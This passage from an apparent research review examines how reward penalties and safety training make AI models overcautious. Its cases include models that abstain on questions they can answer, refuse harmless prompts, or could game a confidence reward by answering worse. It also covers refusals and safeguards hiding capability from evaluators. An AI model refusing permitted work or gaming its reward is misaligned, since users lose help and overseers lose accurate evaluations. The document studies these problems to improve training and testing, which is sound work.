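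### Letting the model practise first

KARL changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one of the model's eight responses to a question is correct, KARL treats the question as solvable, and correct answers earn +1 while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

In the first half of training, half the questions use the KARL reward. The other half give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions don't affect the model. In the second half of training, all questions use the KARL reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

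This helps the model learn, but it also changes the original rule for when to answer. Suppose the other seven responses to a question are all answers, each with a chance q of being right. An abstention then earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − q)⁷. Answering has the higher expected reward when q exceeds this probability, which is true when q is above about 20 per cent. Under the fixed reward, the threshold was 50 per cent. The lower threshold probably explains why so many of Qwen's extra answers were wrong.

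The practice phase still matters. When Llama was trained with the KARL reward on all questions from the start, it answered only 36.0 per cent correctly and abstained on 50.0 per cent. When it stayed in the first stage throughout, it answered 50.6 per cent correctly, but 31.4 per cent of its responses were wrong.

Too much encouragement to answer caused the opposite problem. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers on every question, Llama stopped abstaining and did not resume in the second stage, even though the new reward favoured abstaining on many questions. It never sampled an abstention, so the training method had none to reinforce, just as a frozen robot never attempts the gap crossing that training could reinforce.

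### When answering everything loses

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion), on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, with no option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8 per cent of questions correctly and Qwen 67.5 per cent.

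| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained much more often once the threshold rose above its average accuracy. In every setting, Qwen's accuracy was above the threshold and it answered most questions. The test set had about 100 questions, so each figure could easily be off by several percentage points, but the difference between 78 and 16 per cent is too large to be chance.

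Abstaining on every question was probably not Granite's best policy when abstaining earned 0.3. When abstaining earned 0, Granite answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70 per cent of those right. At that accuracy, answering them would have earned more on average than abstaining, even with the reward for abstaining raised to 0.3.

The same study also shows that a model can attempt more problems without recovering its accuracy. Jha and colleagues first used supervised examples to teach Granite to abstain on questions it had got wrong, then trained it with rewards on mathematics problems. When abstaining earned −0.95, barely better than a wrong answer, the model abstained on 5.4 per cent of the problems. But it got only 25.2 per cent right, compared with 46.0 per cent for the original model given the option to abstain. The supervised stage had apparently damaged its mathematical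 ability as well as its willingness to answer.

### Why the pull towards the base model fails

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that penalties can make a model abstain even on questions it answers well. As with the robot at the gap, the model answers with probability σ(v), and the reward changes v in proportion to σ′(v)m, where m is the expected reward for answering. When the model almost always abstains, σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is close to zero.

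Designers often count on a second force to prevent a collapse. Training usually penalises a model for drifting away from its base version, the model as it was before this training. The size of the drift is measured by the KL divergence, and a coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. If v₀ is the base model's value of v, the two forces together give

dv/dt = σ′(v)[m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor σ′(v) multiplies both terms, so the pull towards the base model fades along with the reward signal.

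Suppose λ is 4.5, 80 per cent of the questions have a 25 per cent chance of a correct answer, and the other 20 per cent have a 95 per cent chance. Answering is then worth −3.13 on the hard questions and +0.73 on the easy ones, or −2.36 on average. With β = 0.01 and a base model that answers 88 per cent of the time, the pull back towards the base model is only 0.07 once the answer rate has dropped to 1 per cent. The average push towards abstaining is more than 30 times stronger. At that answer rate, the shared factor also reduces both to a hundredth of these values.

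The KL penalty for drifting also has an upper limit. For total abstention, the penalty is β times ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 per question, far less than the model loses by answering everything. An entropy bonus is similarly limited. Calculating the KL divergence in the opposite direction would help, because it grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, but standard training does not do this.

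Che and colleagues show that, in the class of models they analyse, removing any one of three conditions prevents the collapse. The first is that answering every question loses reward on average. The second is that the model decides whether to answer each question using parameters shared across questions and a bounded signal of its confidence. The third is that abstaining is an action the model chooses during training.

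Separate parameters prevent it because the answer rate for each question then depends on that question's own incentive. In the example, v would settle at v₀ + m/β for each question, so the model would move towards answering the easy questions and abstaining on the hard ones. In a simulation with separate parameters, the model answered 25.9 per cent of questions, the same share as an ideal decision-maker. With shared parameters, the many hard questions lower the answer rate for the easy ones too.

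Both models that Gao and colleagues trained met the first condition. When prompted, Llama answered 41 per cent of questions correctly and Qwen 34 per cent, both below the threshold of 50 per cent. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised Llama above the threshold but Qwen only to 37 per cent. This may partly explain why Qwen abstained so much more than Llama under the fixed reward.

### A rising reward curve

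The average reward improves during such a collapse. In the example, a model that answers every question earns −2.36 per question, and one that answers a random 1 per cent of them earns about −0.02. The equation used for the robot's escape times implies that a small answer rate shrinks roughly as 1/t, so the average reward rises towards zero roughly as −1/t. Someone watching only the reward curve would see steady progress that gradually levels off, and would miss the falling answer rate.

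A model that answered only the easy questions would earn +0.15 per question on average. The shared parameters slowly learn which questions are worth answering, so a model that abstains on everything may eventually start answering. In one simulation by Che and colleagues, the average reward became positive after about 11,500 units of time, but a deployed model that always picks the more likely option would have started answering only after 30,000 to 50,000. With other settings, it still abstained on every question after 10 million.

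### How normalisation changes the penalty

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions and the eighth is a wrong answer. At λ = 1, the wrong answer's reward is 0.875 below the average and the standard deviation is 0.33. At λ = 9, both numbers are nine times as large, so the advantage is −2.65 in both cases. A correct answer in place of the wrong one would have an advantage of +2.65.

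Once answers are rare, most groups that contain any answer contain only one. Training then pushes the model towards answering only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right, whatever the value of the penalty λ. At λ = 4.5, the model should abstain when its chance of being right is between 50 and 82 per cent, but training encourages some answers to these questions. Che and colleagues calculate that the answer rate for these questions settles at a level that depends on the group size, not the penalty.

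Normalisation can also make a model too cautious. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. When a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.05, answering had the higher expected reward whenever the model had more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. After training from scratch, the model abstained on 99.9 per cent of questions and got none right. With no reward for abstaining, the same method produced a model that got 49.3 per cent right.

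Abstaining was therefore at best a local optimum, with a reward of about 0.05 per question, compared with 0.49 for a policy that training could reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model prefers abstaining because it is easier than multi-step search. Normalising rewards within each group could also explain the preference. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. Once answers become rare, an answer needs a 50 per cent chance of being correct, rather than 5 per cent, before training favours it over abstaining.

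A model that had first learned to search from supervised examples did not collapse. Even when abstaining earned 0.20, it abstained on only 23.9 per cent of questions and got 48.8 per cent right. Learning to search before it was rewarded for abstaining seems to have protected this model, much as simulated agents were protected by learning their task before the full penalty applied. But the examples might also have made the model more used to answering, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

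Zhang and colleagues' remedy sets a separate abstention reward for each question, based on how often an earlier version of the model answered it correctly, and lowers that reward when the whole batch contains too many abstentions. If every response in the batch is an abstention, the reward drops to −1, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. That drop comes too late, because eight equal rewards give no response an advantage over the others. The adjustment therefore has to work while the model still answers sometimes. Starting from scratch, the best version answered 45.9 per cent of questions correctly and abstained on 24.6 per cent.

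He and colleagues provide separate evidence that normalisation hides the size of the penalty. They found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards. When they trained a model with GRPO on many accuracy targets, it abstained at almost the same rate for all of them. They then trained a model without dividing by the standard deviation, and scaled all the rewards down at high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, this model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the highest target.

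Another common change is to discard groups whose rewards are all the same and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this does not change the average effect of the reward per sampled response. Each update gives the model a stronger signal but requires it to generate more responses.

### Silence on questions the model can answer

To test their theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on general-knowledge questions with λ = 4.5. As in the example, 80 per cent were questions the model usually got wrong and 20 per cent were questions it almost always got right. The first token of each response had to be either a symbol for answering or one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability of answering. To rule out normalisation as the cause, they trained without dividing by the standard deviation.

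On 500 other questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell in all three training runs, from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates and to 0.00002 or less by update 8,000.

The model could still answer the questions correctly. At several checkpoints, the researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times, and it was right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In each run, accuracy on at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed above the 82 per cent threshold at every check, even allowing for sampling error. This is the forced-attempt test proposed above for a frozen robot, and it shows that the model was overcautious.

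The researchers identified the cause with a paired set of runs, in which they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers. In these runs, the median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the original runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was exactly 0 and the pull towards the base model was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In one paired run, the reward gradient at the same point was 108.

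These results fit two of the three explanations of overcaution. The collapse began because abstaining scored better than answering across the whole mixture of questions, and it continued because the model was no longer attempting answers. The third explanation, low value estimates from a critic, can't be responsible because the method has no critic. But unlike a robot that hasn't yet learned to cross a gap, the model was already skilled at the questions it stopped answering. It stopped answering them because it did poorly on other questions.

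### The run that recovered

Che and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a single run. It began more cautiously, and when it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51 per cent of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering these questions collapsed by the tenth update and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 updates. The median recovered between the checks at updates 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0. The mean ended at only 0.65, so the model still mostly declined a substantial share of these questions.

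The model's answering fell and then rose within one run while the reward stayed the same, which makes this run the best candidate for a transient overcautious phase among the language-model experiments. In a paired run without the reward signal from hard questions, answering rose to a median of 0.93 over the same ten updates in which this model stopped answering. This suggests that low initial confidence did not cause the model to stop. A single run can't show how often such a recovery occurs. The figures also cover only questions the model should answer, so they don't show whether it kept declining the others.

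Gao and colleagues call their abstention trap "irreversible", while Che and colleagues call the plateau "metastable", meaning long-lasting but not permanent. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Gao and colleagues' runs lasted at most 300 updates at a batch size of 64. The 7B model that recovered would also have looked permanently silent after 300 updates, or even after 6,000.

Gao and colleagues argue that learning stops because all eight responses in a group are abstentions and have equal rewards. This is true for such a group, but the model may still have a small chance of answering. If that chance is 0.0001 per response, and each update uses 64 questions with eight responses each, an answer appears about once every 20 updates. Over 300 updates, the model would learn from about 15 answers, which is too few to expect a recovery.

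The theory doesn't guarantee recovery within any practical amount of training. The three runs with the smaller model had not recovered after 8,000 updates, when their probabilities of answering were far lower than the larger model's. The two studies also used different training methods, and Gao and colleagues allowed refusals in free text, which Che and colleagues did not test. The evidence therefore doesn't justify calling a model's silence irreversible, or promising that the model will recover if training continues.

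One test would be to continue the run that reached total abstention, but force the model to answer in, say, 5 per cent of its responses. A quick recovery would mean that the model had only lacked attempts. The training updates would have to account for the forced answers, because the model would not have chosen them itself.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose a fix that removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The designer applies the penalty rule only after training, by withholding any answer whose reported confidence is below λ/(1 + λ).

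To make the reports honest, training rewards each one with the Brier score

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. The signal to correct a bad report does not fade when the confidence is low, because the model still answers and finds out whether it was right.

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model could raise its score by answering worse and reporting lower confidence. A model that is right with probability q and reports q as its confidence has an expected score of 1 − q + q², which is 0.79 at q = 0.3 but 0.91 at q = 0.1. Che and colleagues add a reward α for each correct answer and prove that any α above 1 removes this incentive. With α = 2, the expected total is 1 + q + q², which always rises with accuracy.

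Neither the three runs with the 1.5B model nor the single run with the 7B model collapsed. In the 1.5B runs, the share of answers above the confidence threshold rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the average squared error of the reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7B run ended with 98 per cent of answers above the threshold, 94 per cent accuracy and an average squared error of 0.05.

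The researchers obtained the model's confidence from a separate linear readout of its internal state, so a model that states its confidence in text might behave differently. All the experiments used one family of models and short questions with known answers, mixed so that answering every question would be a losing strategy.

The fix is to let the model attempt every question at first and learn caution later. This depends on mistakes during training being harmless, as they are when the model gets a quiz question wrong.

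### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can cause a different kind of overcaution, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Much of this training is supervised, meaning the model learns to imitate example responses, with no reward to maximise and no hazard penalty. Studies of it show how caution can spread from one prompt to another, but they do not test how agents respond to penalties.

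Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90 per cent of harmful prompts, and the smallest over 75 per cent. But the models also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as training continued.

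For the smallest model, Lu and colleagues also tracked the probability of refusing an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms. It reached about 10 per cent in the early and middle parts of training. This hints at an early overcautious phase, but it concerns only one prompt, and the model would still have answered most of the time.

They attribute the spread of refusals to the network's shared weights. Training the model to refuse a harmful prompt also makes it more likely to refuse another prompt, to the extent that the two affect the weights in similar ways. This similarity between harmful and harmless-looking prompts was high from the start and stayed fairly stable throughout training, so this source of overcaution doesn't disappear by itself. To counter it, they add an earlier training stage that teaches the model to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

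Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, derive a condition for when a single update on harmful examples raises the log-probability of refusing a harmless prompt relative to that of answering it helpfully. This happens if the update matches the direction that would teach the refusal more closely than the direction that would teach the helpful answer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the updates from harmful examples were very similar to one another and did match the refusal direction more closely. The condition covers only the effect of harmful examples, which helpful answers to harmless prompts in the same training set can counteract.

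As in the abstention experiments, shared weights spread caution from prompts where it is right to prompts where it is wrong. But a supervised model can't run out of experience the way a reinforcement learning agent can, because its training examples supply the helpful answers.

The problem of missing experience returns when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. If a designer trains a model only on harmful prompts and rewards safe answers, the model can earn the full reward by refusing everything. Kim and Kumar (2026) prevent this by including harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They also argue that models refuse too much because they rarely explore what an ambiguous request might mean before deciding whether to answer.

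One method gives two rewards for each response to a harmful prompt. The first is higher, up to a limit, when the model's reasoning explores harmful interpretations, and the second is higher when the final answer is safe. An initial version applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response. The reasoning kept getting more harmful, and this spread to harmless tasks, where the answers became less helpful. Training became stable when each reward applied only to the part of the response it scored.

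The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals among the open models of similar size in the comparison. This supports the remedy, but it does not show that a lack of exploration caused the original refusals, because the method also changes what the model is rewarded for. The model's reasoning can contain harmful material, so a company would have to filter it before showing it to users.

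## What a cautious checkpoint shows about safety

Suppose a team tests the robot at the gap halfway through training, and it mostly stands still and never falls. This supports calling the checkpoint safe only in the sense that it will not fall if the team deploys it unchanged. It is not evidence that the robot would avoid falling if it attempted more crossings, or that later checkpoints from the same run will not fall.

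Even that claim holds only where doing nothing is harmless. A car that stops in the middle of a motorway endangers the people behind it. The claim also requires the surroundings to stay unchanged. A robot that halts because it recognises the edge of a gap may walk over an edge hidden by snow.

The robot's safety if it acted more would depend on its skill, and it rarely shows that skill while standing still. The safety of later checkpoints will depend on how often they act and on skill they have yet to learn. Further training may teach a robot that would fall today to cross safely, but it may also make a capable robot reckless.

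### Failures per episode and per approach

Say the team ran 1,000 episodes. The robot approached the gap once in each of 20 episodes, stayed away in the other 980, and never fell. When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. With n = 1,000, the robot falls in at most about 0.3 per cent of episodes. With n = 20, it falls in at most 13.9 per cent of its approaches.

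The bound of 0.3 per cent is correct for a robot that keeps approaching the gap in 2 per cent of episodes. If a later checkpoint approaches it in 90 per cent of episodes with the same skill, the test does not rule out falls in up to 0.9 × 13.9 = 12.5 per cent of episodes, about 40 times the original bound. The later checkpoint may well fall much less often than that.

Twenty approaches are too few even to show that crossing is worthwhile. With a penalty weight of 10, the break-even failure rate is 9.1 per cent, and the team would need 32 approaches without a fall to bring the upper bound below that. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent, they would need 299. A robot that approaches the gap in 2 per cent of episodes would take about 15,000 episodes to make that many approaches.

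The 13.9 per cent figure may still be too low. If the robot turned back at the edge in 15 of its 20 approaches, it crossed only five times, and the upper bound per crossing is 45 per cent. It may also have approached only when the gap was narrow or the ground was level. A less cautious successor will try the harder crossings too, so its failure rate per approach could be higher even if it is equally skilled.

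### When failures overstate the risk

The opposite mistake is to judge the final agent by its falls during training. Suppose the recovering robot makes 1,000 attempts and its failure rate drops steadily from 30 to 2 per cent. It falls about 160 times, or in 16 per cent of its attempts, which is eight times its final failure rate. Random exploration and network resets during training add falls that a deployed robot would not have.

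In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how outdated such records become. They took starting conditions from the training records of three simulated agents and reran them with each agent's final version. A parking car had to reach a free space, a humanoid had to stay upright, and a self-driving car had to stay on the road.

| Task | Conditions run again | Failed in training, passed at the end | Passed in training, failed at the end | Failure rate in the training record | Failure rate of the final agent |
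|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

The parking car's failure rate in the training record was almost twice its actual rate, while the self-driving car's was slightly below its actual rate. The final self-driving car also left the road on 291 tracks that an earlier version had completed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. Even so, neither a failure nor a success during training proves whether the final agent is safe.

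The parking car fails if it collides or doesn't park, so a car that never moves has the same failure rate as one that always crashes. The drop in the failure rate from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent could come from fewer collisions, less hesitation or both. Anyone using such data to study caution therefore needs to record the two kinds of failure separately.

### Best and final checkpoints

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compared the checkpoint with the highest reward per step in each training run to the final one, after a million steps. They trained controllers for an upright pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart (cart-pole) and a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. Each controller chooses an action and how long to wait before its next decision, and it gets more reward for waiting longer.

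One version had a safety layer that takes over when it predicts the machine will tilt past a set angle. Another had only a penalty with an adjustable multiplier. The table gives averages over three training runs, with 100 test episodes for each.

| Machine | Multiplier: time spent past the angle limit, best → final | Safety layer: share of steps on which it took over, best → final |
|---|---|---|
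| Pendulum | 8% → 43% | 0.4% → 0.5% |
| Cart-pole | 0% → 0.3% | 0.04% → 11.6% |
| Drone | 35% → 59% | 2% → 12% |

With the multiplier, whether the agent looks safe on the pendulum depends heavily on the checkpoint and also on the run. The final figure of 43 per cent of time past the limit has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across three runs, so one run must have spent nearly all its time past the limit while another spent little or none.

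The low figures for the cart-pole are misleading. An episode ends as soon as the pole tilts past the 12-degree limit, so even a controller that drops the pole every time spends almost no time past it. Haroon and colleagues report that the final controllers' episodes often ended early. Counting failures per episode would have revealed this.

The safety layer prevents violations by design, so counting violations would show no difference between the best and final checkpoints. But the final cart-pole controllers needed the layer far more often, though how often also varied widely between runs. The whole system may be equally safe at both checkpoints, but without the layer, the final learned policy would be riskier than the best one.

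These results show that testing one checkpoint is no substitute for testing another, but they are not evidence of an overcautious phase. A pendulum falls if its controller does nothing, so freezing was never safe. The comparison also favours the best checkpoint, because the researchers selected it for its high reward.

### A ranking that longer training reversed

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained policies to heat and cool simulated buildings, where doing nothing is also unsafe because rooms can drift out of their comfortable temperature range. They compared a fixed penalty for discomfort, a penalty with an adjustable multiplier, and a projection method that replaces each action with the nearest one predicted to keep the room comfortable.

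The table shows the loss per step in thousandths, where lower is better. The loss combines discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and the part due to discomfort is in brackets.

| Training steps | Runs per method | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 3 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 2 | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
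| 3 million | 2 | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

At 400,000 steps, projection had the lowest average loss, although individual runs overlapped. At 3 million steps, projection had the highest average loss and the multiplier had the lowest. The researchers did not identify why projection got worse, but they suggest that the policy may learn as if its own action had caused the result, when the building received the corrected action instead.

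Discomfort is the closest thing to a hazard in this task, and the ranking by discomfort never changed, with projection always causing the least and the fixed penalty the most. The reversal came entirely from energy and carbon. But discomfort under the fixed penalty was 5.7 at 400,000 steps and 21.2 at 3 million, so an evaluation at the earlier checkpoint would have understated the final discomfort almost fourfold. With two or three runs per method, and different runs before and after 400,000 steps, some of this could be chance.

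### Using weaker agents to find failures

When an agent rarely fails, random testing takes many episodes to show how it fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran as many episodes as were used in training could still, by chance, see no falls.

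Researchers found rare failures faster by learning from earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. They trained a network on the training records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They then drew many random starting conditions, tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Finding a failure took 33 episodes for the typical humanoid agent, compared with 110,000 with random testing, and 5 instead of 1,000 for a simulated racing car.

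A simpler method was to test the final agent on the exact situations in which earlier versions had failed. This was often better than random testing, but for one humanoid it found no failures because the agent had learned to handle those situations without becoming safe in general.

Deliberately choosing dangerous situations produces too many failures, so Uesato and colleagues corrected for it when estimating the overall risk. Let f(x) be the predicted risk of starting condition x. They drew conditions at random and kept each one with probability √f(x). A failure then counted for

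Z/√f(x)

where Z is the average of √f(x) over all ordinary starting conditions. If the selection makes a condition ten times more common in the tests than in ordinary use, a failure there counts for a tenth. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that f is never zero where the agent can fail. Poor predictions only make it less precise. To estimate the humanoid's risk to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence, the method needed 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000.

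They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid checkpoints. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so its results gave no basis for choosing among them. The guided method selected a checkpoint more than three times as reliable as one chosen from those 36.

Uesato and colleagues point out that predictions learned from weaker agents usually overestimate the final agent's risk, as predictions based on the recovering robot's falls would. An overall overestimate does little harm when searching for failures, because the search only needs to identify which situations are most dangerous. The method does depend on the assumption that earlier agents fail in similar ways to the final one.

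A frozen agent breaks this assumption because it is more timid than its successors, not clumsier. It never starts to cross, so its record contains no falls from the middle of the beam, and a network trained mostly on that record could learn that the beam is safe. The useful failures would come from before the freeze or during the recovery, so testers should record both periods and give the network the attempt rate and the stage of training as inputs.

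Later work has improved the search for failures. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also trained a predictor on the training record, but they altered promising situations step by step to raise the predicted risk instead of only picking from random ones. They found 50 per cent more failures than Uesato and colleagues' sampling method on parking, humanoid and driving tasks. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends this search to favour situations that differ from one another, which matters when many failures have the same cause.

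Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict whole episodes step by step, including the agent's actions. With 50 tests each, their best method found on average 14.5 new failures in parking (compared with 11.2 for the best competing predictor), 21.5 for the humanoid (compared with 17.6) and 12.2 in driving (compared with 6.8). Such a model could be useful for studying caution because it predicts what the agent does before a failure. But it learns the agent's actions from the training record, so a long freeze in that record could also lead it to predict too little movement for an agent that has since recovered.

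### Predicting behaviour from the training history

Predicting behaviour from the planned training would help us judge what later checkpoints will do. Brown and Young (2026) developed a method for this, latent policy gradients, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents, with one run each, to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Some agents had one training stage, and others had a second stage with a different target. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

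The method replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten numbers that represent how much the agent values different colours and shapes. Together these numbers give each object a value v. If the maze has one object, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is σ(v), the same function that gave the frozen robot's attempt rate.

For each stage of training, the method adjusts the ten numbers in the direction that would make the agent reach its target more often. The size of each adjustment is proportional to

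(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v))

where τ is the weight of an entropy bonus. The adjustments stop when v reaches 1/τ. As in the frozen robot's escape, the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) makes learning slow when v is very low.

Brown and Young fitted 57 settings that all the agents share, including how strongly each colour or shape influences what the agent learns. Even when they fitted these settings using only agents with one training stage, the method predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tested. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, so predictions based only on the latest stage were worse. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse.

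The method does not yet predict caution. These mazes contained no dangerous objects, and every step without reaching the target had a small penalty, so agents had no reason to wait. The method does allow for an agent that reaches neither object, which could be a starting point. A further experiment could add a hazard with a negative value, train agents with several penalty weights, and check whether the method predicts when they freeze and when they recover. The method would also have to predict skill, because how much an agent values a target does not determine how often it will fall on the way there.

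### What refusals can hide

A language model that refuses dangerous tasks is like a robot that stays away from the gap. If the model refuses 980 out of 1,000 tasks and fails at the other 20, its true success rate on the tasks it attempts could still be as high as 13.9 per cent. Che and colleagues used a forced-answer test to find this kind of hidden ability in a model that had almost stopped answering.

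Developers can test for hidden ability with a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they train to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5, according to the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, and the fully trained model refused to help with one. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 in its influence-campaign test.

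Opus 5's refusals are evidence that the released model is safe if people use it unchanged. The helpful-only version performed poorly, which is evidence that the released model would pose little danger of this kind even if someone overcame its refusals. If the helpful-only version had been able to run a campaign, safety would have depended on the refusals alone.

A helpful-only version is not a perfect substitute, since the training that makes it cooperative may also change its abilities. Comparing checkpoints can provide a second check. If a language model's success at a dangerous task drops to zero between two checkpoints while its refusals rise sharply, it has probably become unwilling rather than unable. If its success drops without a rise in refusals, it may have lost the ability, or it may be trying less hard.

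Safeguards outside the model can cause a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards could switch to a less capable model. On one benchmark, this happened in every case. A low score obtained this way is weak evidence of what Fable 5 itself can do.

High refusal rates do not show good judgement. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests with only harmful requests cannot distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses everything, and that testers should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

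### A test protocol

A tester should report attempts, exposure and failures together. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three checkpoints of the robot at the gap, each tested in 1,000 episodes. The upper bounds are at 95 per cent confidence.

| Checkpoint | Approaches | Crossings attempted | Falls | Upper bound per episode | Upper bound per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.3% | 45% |
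| Recovering | 500 | 400 | 60 | 7.4% | 18% |
| Final | 900 | 880 | 18 | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Measured by falls per episode, the frozen robot is the safest, and later training made the robot less safe. But the test gives almost no evidence of how well the frozen robot can cross, while the final robot has shown that it can. The bound per episode is the relevant one if the team will deploy the frozen copy unchanged in a place where standing still is harmless. If the team will continue training, or ask the robot to cross more often, it needs the bound per attempt.

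To get enough exposure, the tester can start episodes at the edge of the gap and partway across. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent then takes 299 episodes without a fall instead of about 15,000. If the robot still refuses to move, the tester has to force the first steps, as in the test of the critic. The starting positions and speeds should come from robots that do cross, because a robot placed on a beam in an impossible posture will fall however skilled it is. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, the tester multiplies the failure rate per approach by the share of episodes with an approach. The tester has to measure that share in ordinary episodes, and measure it again for any later checkpoint.

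Next, the tester should compare greedy actions (always the most likely one) with actions sampled from the robot's probabilities. Suppose the robot has a 1 per cent chance of starting to cross at each decision and makes 100 decisions per episode. It never starts with greedy actions, but it starts in 63 per cent of episodes with sampled ones. The same checkpoint can therefore look frozen or active depending on how the tester chooses actions. Chen and colleagues tested only the average action of each heating policy, and Haroon and colleagues also tested their controllers without randomness, so neither study shows how much this choice matters.

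The main result should use the same action selection as the deployed system, whether greedy or sampled, but results from the other setting are also informative. If the robot often crosses and rarely falls when its actions are sampled, it already has skill that it does not use when it acts greedily. If it often falls when sampled, its clean record under greedy selection depends on nobody changing the setting.

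A series of checkpoints shows whether the attempt rate is stable. If it is rising, the failure rate per episode at one checkpoint will soon be out of date. The checkpoints must be close enough together to catch the change. Che and colleagues' larger model recovered between two checks about 1,600 updates apart. A team could measure the attempt rate frequently, which takes little compute for a language model, and save extra checkpoints whenever it changes. The reward curve is a poor substitute because it can rise while a model stops answering altogether.

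Testing many checkpoints also creates a risk of picking a lucky one. If 50 checkpoints all fall in 1 per cent of approaches and each makes 20 approaches, about 41 of them will have no falls. The tester should therefore run new episodes with the chosen checkpoint and report only those results as evidence of its safety.

Finally, the tester can continue training a few copies of the checkpoint in simulation and measure their attempts and failures. At least one copy should keep the same reward. Others could have a lower penalty or some forced attempts, to show how easily a change would make the robot act. If a copy starts crossing after a few hundred updates and falls often, the original's caution gives little assurance that later versions will be safe. If none of the copies starts crossing, the evidence is weaker, because an agent that rarely tries can take many thousands of updates to recover.
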